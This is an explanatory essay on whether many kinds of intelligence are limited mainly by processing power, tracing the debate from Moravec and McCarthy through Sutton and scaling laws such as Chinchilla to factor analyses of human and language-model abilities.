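# Are Different Kinds of Intelligence Limited Mainly by Processing Power?

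## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

According to the processing-power claim, many seemingly very different abilities are limited mainly by a shortage of computation. On this view, a machine that can't recognise a friend's face in a crowd, work out the best order for a day's errands or lift an egg without cracking it fails at all three mostly because it can't do enough calculations in the time it has, or couldn't while it was learning. Researchers who reject the claim think each ability has its own obstacle, perhaps a lack of data, a missing idea about how to write the program, or the lack of a body to practise with.

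"Compute" means an amount of computation, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Most current AI systems are trained models, which are large collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers by running through examples and adjusting the numbers little by little until the errors shrink. Inference means using the finished model on a task. A developer pays for training once and for inference at every use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Suleyman (2026), in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, put the training compute of early systems, from about 2010, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP and that of today's largest models above 10²⁶, a trillionfold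 rise.

### Moravec's argument from animals and from eyes

In 1976 Hans Moravec was a doctoral student at Stanford, working on a robot cart that steered by television camera. He recalled in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that even in 1980 the cart took five hours to cover 30 metres. His work on the cart led to his essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), which is still the fullest early case for the processing-power claim.

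The argument starts from the observation that large brains and flexible behaviour arose several times on separate branches of the animal kingdom. An octopus has a ring-shaped brain around its gullet, and its last common ancestor with humans had little more than a primitive net of nerves. Yet Moravec described a film in which an octopus works out how to pull the cork from a sunken fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Birds use other regions of the forebrain to do what mammals do with the cortex. On Moravec's account, the cleverest animals share a large number of neurons. About a hundred neurons run most animals that stay in one place, and a thousand are enough for a slug. He associated a million with the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, a billion with vision that forms images, and a hundred billion with anything near human intelligence.

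Moravec concluded that intelligence need not be so hard to build, since it had evolved repeatedly. The neuron counts also suggest the stronger claim that the amount of nervous tissue matters more than its layout. That would imply that elephants and sperm whales, which have much larger brains than people, are more intelligent. Moravec accepted this, writing that modern humans are probably not the most intelligent animals individually and owe their position to culture.

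Moravec then estimated the size of the shortage. He treated the million fibres of the optic nerve as a million-pixel picture that arrives ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation near the retina, such as picking out edges. He therefore estimated that human vision performs a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10, the mainframe on which he worked, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so human vision was 1.6 million times faster by this estimate. Moravec cut the figure to 100,000 because a clever program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

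Moravec's second estimate did not depend on vision. He defined computing power as the information in a system's next change of state, divided by the time the change takes. If all N possible next states are equally likely and each takes time t, computing power is log₂(N)/t bits per second. Forty billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch every thousandth of a second, give 40 × 10¹² bits per second. The PDP-10's figure was at most about 10⁷, and Moravec put the difference at a factor of roughly a million. The rough agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second counts the states a system could enter, whether or not the changes do useful work. By that measure, a box of gas would have more computing power than either the brain or the computer.

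Moravec's practical argument does not depend on the exact figure. He compared AI to early aviation, where engineers with weak engines had to get everything else right. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and it is easier to refine the aerodynamics once you have a bad aeroplane to experiment on. He argued that AI researchers were likewise spending years looking for shortcuts that might not exist, when on faster machines they could have tested rival schemes against each other and learned from the results. He thought the hardware could be ready in about ten years, which was far too optimistic.

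### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, helped write the 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to that proposal, the obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs, not the capacity of the machines. McCarthy took the same position in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a file from 29 May 1976. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked in later years that the field was short of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

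Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false" and tested it with the essay's own arithmetic. If vision takes a thousand operations per picture, and each takes the PDP-10 160 seconds, then the machine should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would need only 32,000 seconds. McCarthy therefore asked where the demonstration was.

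The objection is a good one, because a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. If speed were all that was missing, the programs should have worked, only slowly. In 1976 nobody had a program that could see as well as a person, even at one picture every two days. But the objection is weaker against Moravec's point about experiments. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each picture gets about four results a week, and will take a long time to find out which program works.

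McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted. The two men were to some extent answering different questions, and quite possibly both were right. McCarthy asked whether a suitable program for existing machines could exist, while Moravec asked how people would find one soonest.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

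*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that limited computing power can explain why AI progressed slowly after 1960 even though computers improved enormously, because AI researchers hardly shared in the improvement. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed near one MIPS (a million instructions per second), which Moravec rated as barely equal to an insect. The first AI laboratories owned some of the largest computers of their day. As money grew scarce and research groups multiplied, researchers used falling prices to buy more machines instead of faster ones. A whole laboratory shared a PDP-10 in the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s a researcher might have a $10,000 workstation to himself, but both machines ran at about one MIPS.

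Moravec was also responding to the many researchers who thought that ordinary computers would be enough with the right program. He attributed their mistake to computers' success at arithmetic. People do sums slowly and badly, so even a weak computer beats them and looks powerful. The same computer looks hopeless at seeing, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years (a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox).

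The computing power available to AI programs began to grow again after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Over the same years, computers began to take dictation and robots began to drive across country. Moravec gave rough estimates of the power needed for vision tasks: one MIPS to track a white line, ten to follow a patch of grey, a hundred to follow a road, and a thousand for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. He used chess as a comparison. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the decades when the power available to other AI programs wasn't growing, and chess programs had kept improving, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a three-million-MIPS computer, but only at chess.

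Moravec also had a new estimate for the whole brain. Robot-vision programs needed about a hundred instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, which comes to 1,000 MIPS, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg, one of several commentators on the paper, doubted that the retina, which is flat and highly specialised, was representative of the whole brain. He counted signals between groups of cortical cells and got a figure a hundred times higher.

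The economist Robin Hanson raised a more troubling criticism in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because processor speed so plainly limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told about the world, and Moravec's examples left such problems out. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec agreed that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed, and that larger AI systems would take far more experiment and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. This comes close to abandoning his claim. The freeze explains well why robots could not cross a room in 1985, but it is weaker evidence about abilities in general, because the supporting cases come from fields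 where speed was most likely to be the limit.

### Sutton, scaling and the "Compute Theory of Everything"

Rich Sutton, known for his work on programs that learn by trial and reward, moved the argument from hardware to research strategy in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described a pattern he saw across seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and a more general method that can use large amounts of compute eventually overtakes the program. Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computation, which makes vastly more of it available in slightly more time than one research project takes. He named search (trying many possibilities) and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more compute.

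His cases were chess, the board game Go, speech and vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat rivals that contained expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), and allowed that many of Sutton's examples were good ones. But one of them, computer vision, also partly counts against Sutton's argument. Sutton wrote that modern vision networks keep only convolution and a few kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in a picture. People built it in because they knew that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right, so it reflects a little human knowledge of the subject. Sutton could fairly answer that needing so little supports his claim. The disagreement is then about how much human design remains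 in the winning systems and how much of their success it explains, and a list of successes can't settle that.

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) raised a different difficulty. He accepted that compute and general methods keep winning, but asked which problems this holds for. Two of Sutton's four cases are games with exact rules, and the other two are perception tasks for which people can collect recordings and pictures in bulk. Extending the pattern from these to, say, running a company is a guess, though it may be a good one.

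The version of the claim that shaped the current debate is about neural networks, the trained models behind today's language systems. Gwern Branwen set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay responding to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year. The hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. The strong form holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train bigger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on so many different tasks. A sceptical answer, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, forecast that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, which now looks wrong.

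In *Reflections on 2025*, published on 30 December 2025, Albanie (2025) called the idea the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traced it from Moravec through Sutton to the present. Samuel Albanie, who now works on the evaluation of AI models, had spent months at Oxford designing vision networks by hand before a simpler system with far more training compute beat them in early 2021. The essay is partly humorous, but its argument is sincere. As evidence, it offers one person's account of what changed his mind, from the field where the claim was always strongest. A blog post that reprinted part of it, New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), made the usual objection that enough compute is necessary but not sufficient, and that language models are too limited a design for more compute to solve everything.

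### One slogan, several claims

Moravec is an unusual forerunner of the scaling hypothesis. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a report on a magazine interview with him, he expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules and regarded the neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton was studying a few doors away in the 1980s as a dead end. The success of neural networks therefore supports his emphasis on processing power but counts against his view of how that power would be used.

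Moravec estimated the speed a computer would need to do a brain's work from moment to moment, which is inference, whereas the scaling hypothesis is mainly about training. He anticipated this difference, imagining factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from large collections of examples and pass the results on to every robot. But a system can have plenty of compute for one and too little for the other, so "more processing power" is ambiguous.

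In other exchanges, the participants talk past each other about whether processing power is sufficient for intelligence. Wlodzislaw Duch, another of the 1998 commentators, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and that not much had come of it. He argued that speed was necessary, but so was the proper structure. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse, with a brain a thousand times smaller than a man's, could achieve human intelligence. Presumably it could not, but that shows only that size is necessary, which Duch had not denied.

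Moravec stated the claim most clearly in reply to a question from Hanson. If progress depends on the computer power each researcher has, Hanson asked, why not dismiss nearly all the researchers and give the rest supercomputers? In Moravec's toy model, where the price of computing halved every year, a thousand researchers at ordinary workstations reached human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have enough power by year 14, but he did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error, since "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He agreed that other bottlenecks would take over under extreme conditions, but held that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". This is a claim about what was scarcest in 1998, so someone could accept it for that year and deny it for 1976 or 2026.

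## What would it mean for an ability to be limited by processing power?

Moravec's remark about the pacing factor concerned 1998 only. Other people use much the same words for a claim about history, or about what is possible in principle. There are four claims to keep apart:

- More compute, with nothing else changed, would improve the ability now.
- Growth in compute explains most of the ability's improvement so far.
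- With enough compute, existing methods would reach any level of the ability.
- The same shortage of compute holds back many abilities at once.

Sutton's examples are evidence about the past, whereas Branwen's scaling hypothesis is mostly about what existing methods could achieve. Any of the four claims can be true while the other three are false, though they are easy to confuse.

A company's translation program could improve for ten years because staff kept collecting translated text, while the computer stayed the same. None of that improvement would have come from more processing power, but a bigger computer would now let staff train a larger model and remove a few more errors. The limits of the text would still keep the translations from being perfect. A bigger computer would also not help the company's warehouse robots, whose grippers are too clumsy.

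Some evidence supports the claim about the past. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. But suppose faster computers improved a weather service's forecasts for forty years, until its program was extracting everything it could from the available measurements. After that, a faster computer wouldn't improve the forecasts without more weather stations. Other abilities might have a quite different history.

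Codebreaking shows how existing methods could be enough in principle but useless in practice. A program that tries every key will eventually find a 256-bit one, but there are about 10⁷⁷ to try, so a computer a million times faster would still have practically no chance. If past codebreakers succeeded because of other people's mistakes, processing power also explains little of the history of codebreaking. Trying every key also doesn't help with other abilities, such as driving a car.

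Finally, a laboratory might train one model to translate, write programs and tutor children, using all its text and all its computers. If its training method needs more of both to improve any of these abilities, the shortage of compute limits all three, but buying computers alone would improve none of them. If the laboratory's past gains came from better methods, and its current method has a limit, the claims about history and about unlimited compute are also false.

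### Bottlenecks, substitutes and complements

The laboratory has trouble because it needs two things together. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The bottleneck is the input that would raise output most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. *MLSYSIM* (Reddi, 2026) defines the binding constraint on a computer system in much the same way. For a fair comparison, the increases must match in some respect, such as percentage or cost.

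Let K be compute, X some other input such as data or researchers' time, and Y performance. Both inputs start at 1. If they are perfect substitutes, either can replace the other and Y = (K + X)/2, so ten times the compute raises performance from 1 to 5.5. If they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, Y is whichever of K and X is smaller, so ten times the compute leaves performance at 1.

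Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. A common formula for them, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research, is, with equal weights:

Y = (½Kʳ + ½Xʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With σ = 2, ten times the compute raises performance to 4.3, and adding more keeps raising it without limit. With σ = ½, ten times the compute raises performance to only 1.8, and no amount can raise it past 2. More compute can therefore improve performance now even when unlimited compute would not improve it very much.

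The bottleneck also changes as compute grows. In the σ = ½ case, after the tenfold increase in compute, doubling compute would raise performance from 1.8 to 1.9, while doubling the other input instead would raise it to 3.3.

### A worked example: Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of training compute. They fitted the results to a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute:

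L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word. The A term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the B term is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

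The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The team's test model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Dividing 406.4 by 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives a model-size term of about 0.083, and dividing 410.7 by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives a data term of about 0.163. Adding these to E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94, which is roughly the loss from guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

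Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. Ten times the parameters therefore takes as much computation as ten times the tokens. The larger model would cut the size term by 0.045, from 0.083 to 0.038, while the extra text would cut the data term by 0.078, from 0.163 to 0.086, so by these constants data is the bottleneck. If no more text is available, the data term stays at 0.163 whatever the size of the model. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85, hardly better than the 1.86 that Chinchilla would reach with ten times the text.

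Whether this makes Chinchilla "limited by compute" depends on what "compute alone" means, because training on more text also takes more compute. A developer with plenty of unused text needs only more compute, while one who has run out can use extra compute to train a larger model or to try to make up for the missing data, for example by repeating the same text.

The diagnosis also depends on the constants, and the published ones were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, set aside five outliers, and fitted the same formula again. One sign of the error was that the original constants give an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their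 fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error. With the exponent b at 0.2849, its value before rounding, the data term is 0.142 instead of 0.163.

The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They give Chinchilla nearly equal terms for model size (0.081) and data (0.075). The table shows how much each change would lower the loss.

| Change to Chinchilla | Training compute | Fall in loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Fall in loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
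|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the parameters | 10 times | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 10 times the tokens | 10 times | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| 3.2 times each | 10 times | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Infinitely many parameters | unlimited | 0.083 | 0.081 |

With the original constants, more text is the best of the three ways to spend ten times the compute. Increasing both model size and text is best with the new constants, and neither input is much of a bottleneck. An appendix to the re-estimate lists constants from a fit that keeps the five outliers, and these would make the model-size term twice the data term. That would reverse the first diagnosis, but I would not be surprised if this result disappeared with more data, because the standard error of B in that fit is about five times B itself.

 

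The formula is also open to doubt. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. For each set, they found constants that fit the runs at least as well as the standard procedure's but gave very different forecasts for larger models. The forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

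Adding the two terms also implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it helps a large one more, so size and data partly act as complements. Their corrected formula still has a data term that increasing model size can't remove. The evidence for the floor, E, is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to 117 runs on program code, and the one with the slightly smaller error has no floor. Formulas that give similar results over the measured range can therefore make different predictions for unlimited compute.

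### Which compute, and which part of the machine?

The worked example concerns only training compute. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, took about as much compute to train as Chinchilla but has four times as many parameters, so it needs roughly four times the inference compute for each token it generates. Inference compute can also be scarcer than training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

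Developers also need compute for experiments to find out which methods work. Moravec was describing a shortage of this kind of compute when he argued that faster machines would let researchers test rival schemes, whereas McCarthy's 44-hour picture was about inference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for training, inference and experiments as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside labour and data.

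Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether compute for experiments can replace researchers, using estimates of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that the two are strong substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, and the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. Both estimates are weak because they rest on 27 yearly observations and assume that every firm always spent a third as much compute on research as on training.

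A computer can also be slow because it is waiting for data from memory or from other chips, even when it has arithmetic capacity to spare. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a language model reads a prompt all at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while the rate at which they could move data to and from memory rose only 17-fold.

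In an example from Reddi, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes, too much for a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two chips, each reading 3.35 terabytes a second, need about 21 thousandths of a second to read all the parameters. For a single user, each token takes at least that long, and faster arithmetic would not shorten that minimum. Serving many users together helps because each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user.

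Training has a similar limit, though a distant one. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that delays in starting operations and passing messages between chips would cap a three-month training run at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for a standard design. That is about 30,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train today's largest models. If memory and wiring count as part of a computer's power, as a defender of the processing-power claim could fairly argue, then the claim is about hardware in general, and counting FLOP is the wrong way to measure that power.

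### What changed, and what stayed the same?

Many disagreements about compute arise from differences in what experimenters varied and what they held fixed. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. They traced the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one training length and one learning-rate schedule for every model. The schedule shrinks the adjustments to a model as training goes on. Partway through a long run, the adjustments are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be in a shorter run planned to end at that point. Using these mid-run losses to estimate the results of shorter runs made training on less text look worse than it was, which distorted the comparison between model size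 and amount of text.

Chinchilla and Gopher make a better comparison, because their training used about the same amount of compute but split it differently between model size and text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. More compute can't explain the improvement, but the comparison is imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the procedure for adjusting the parameters, which helped somewhat.

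Records of past progress are harder to interpret, as chess illustrates. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs since 1957. They also cite a test in which a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, and note that old programs play much better on modern machines. Because hardware and methods improved over the same decades, a statistical comparison can easily attribute gains to hardware alone when they needed both.

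To find out whether more compute would improve an ability now, researchers have to add compute while keeping the data and method the same. To explain past gains, they have to test old methods on new machines and new methods on old ones. If the claim covers many abilities, they have to try the same increase in compute on a wide range of tasks. Nobody can run an experiment with unlimited compute, so claims about it have to rest on a mathematical proof or on extrapolation from measurements.

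## Is there one intelligence or many, in people and in machines?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models. This pattern accounts for much of the appeal of the idea that one shortage holds back many abilities at once. One possible explanation for the pattern is that a single quantity lies behind all the scores, and that in machines this quantity is compute. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether a single quantity explains people's scores, and researchers who study AI models have borrowed their methods.

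### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. Suppose five pupils take three tests:

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average on every test is 6. To find the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic, we multiply each pupil's distance from the average on one test by their distance on the other, and add the results: (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (−1 × 0) + (−2 × −2) = 8. Dividing by 10, the sum of the squared distances on either test, gives a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The other two pairs of tests each have a correlation of 0.7.

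If the tests correlate only because of a single factor, g, each pupil's score is g multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder unrelated to the other tests. The correlation between two tests then equals the product of their loadings. If v, a and p are the loadings for vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, then v × a = 0.8, v × p = 0.7 and a × p = 0.7. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives v² = 0.8, so the loadings are 0.89 for vocabulary, 0.89 for arithmetic and 0.78 for puzzles. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that g accounts for, and this share averages 74% across the three tests.

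Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. For this table, that sum captures 82%. The figure is higher because a component also includes some of the variation specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

This arithmetic doesn't show what g is. It could be quick thinking, good schooling or having eaten breakfast. The method also measures only differences among the pupils. If all five had equally fast brains, speed could limit all their scores without adding anything to the correlations.

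### The general factor in people

In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that children's results in quite different subjects were correlated, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. This correlation is among the best-replicated findings in psychology, according to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*. In a broad set of tests, one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

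The general factor leaves much of the variation in test scores unexplained, and some of the remainder also follows a pattern. Two verbal tests usually correlate more with each other than either does with a test of rotating shapes in the mind. The most widely accepted model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, therefore has three layers, as *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) describes. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned) are in the middle, and the general factor is at the top.

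Psychologists mostly agree that they can calculate such a factor, but they disagree about what it is. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Others have proposed mental speed, which is close to explaining human intelligence by processing power, or working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) complained that a century of research had produced no consensus. They compared two ways of understanding a factor. It could be like temperature, which causes the readings on different thermometers to agree, or like an economic index, which summarises many figures that move together but doesn't cause any of them. The correlations alone can't tell us which of the two g resembles.

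Howard Gardner rejected the general factor and proposed separate intelligences, eventually eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, visual-spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, musical, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic. He held that each runs on its own neural networks. If so, each would have its own capacity, and extra capacity for music would not help with algebra.

The evidence suggests that Gardner's eight intelligences are not independent. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) reviews the few studies that have tested this. Visser and colleagues gave 200 people tests for all eight intelligences and found that most of the scores correlated. Gardner objected that all the tests relied on language and logic, even those meant to measure something else. The objection is fair, since a music test with difficult written instructions is partly a reading test.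 But another study gave 294 children Gardner's own assessment tasks, and their scores on the six intelligences it covered still shared a single factor. That study also poses a problem for the theory of one general factor, because the children's scores on a conventional set of ability tests formed a second factor, and no common factor covered both sets.

Gardner's defenders cite brain research. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences. But this doesn't show that there are eight, because the same studies could probably have been sorted under five or twelve headings. Waterhouse adds that brain networks typically serve several functions, and that nobody has directly looked for the separate networks the theory requires.

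### Correlation without a common resource

At least three explanations of the general factor don't involve a single shared mental resource, so Gardner's failure doesn't show that people have one.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the first in 1916. His sampling theory holds that the mind has many small, independent processes, and that every test draws on some of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses a random 60. Two tests will then share 36 on average, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. A general factor would appear in the results even though the 100 processes are independent.

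Critics of the theory, including Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, pointed out that some very narrow tests load highly on g, even though they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem like nearly the same task, yet scores on the two often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

Van der Maas and others proposed a second explanation, mutualism, in 2006. On this view abilities help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to reason, and reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. The model borrows an equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

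dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its rate of growth, and Kᵢ the limit it would reach alone, which depends on the person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. If there are just two abilities, with M = 0.3 in both directions, and their limits vary equally among people and are uncorrelated, the final abilities will have a correlation of 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. In the full model, if every ability helps every other equally, the pattern of correlations is the same as that of a single factor with equal loadings. Researchers could not then use any set of adult test scores to distinguish the two explanations,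 although one has a single cause and the other has a separate limit for each ability.

Evidence about children could provide a better test of mutualism. Gilles Gignac argued that mutualism predicts weak correlations between abilities in early childhood, before the abilities have had time to strengthen each other, but that the general factor is stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

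The third explanation is process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway set out in 2016. It develops Thomson's idea using research on working memory. A test item needs some processes specific to its subject, such as reading, and some general ones, such as keeping attention on the task. The general processes are used in many tests, but no single process is necessary for every item, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains. Within a subject, one strong process can make up for a weak one. The general processes can't make up for each other, according to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*. A person with poor control of attention will therefore do badly on many tests, even if their other processes are strong.

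This comes closest of the three to the processing-power claim, because it allows a single weakness to limit many abilities. But the weakness is in a particular process, which could differ from person to person, so more total capacity would not necessarily fix it.

### The same methods applied to language models

By 2023 there were enough language models to run the same analysis on them. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together they accounted for 82% of the variation.

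All three factors rose with model size. The correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Models that had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). So a change in training may improve one ability at the expense of another, which is hard to explain if a single quantity determines every ability. However, the sample was small, the statistical fit was poor, and many of the models were versions of GPT-3 or its contemporaries.

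A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made the connection with compute explicit. They analysed 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built by the same recipe. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

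S = θ log C + ν

S is the capability score and C is the training compute. Within a model family, every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same amount to S. This is better evidence for the processing-power claim than a bare correlation, because models in one family differ mainly in scale. But θ and ν differ between families, so two models with equal training compute can have quite different scores, which shows that how a model is built and trained also matters. The benchmarks were all written tests of abilities such as general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and writing short programs.

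*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested whether the general factor in such studies is an ability or only a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. Across 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning questions, the average correlation between sets was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that a model's size predicted. Size therefore explains less than half of the common variation.

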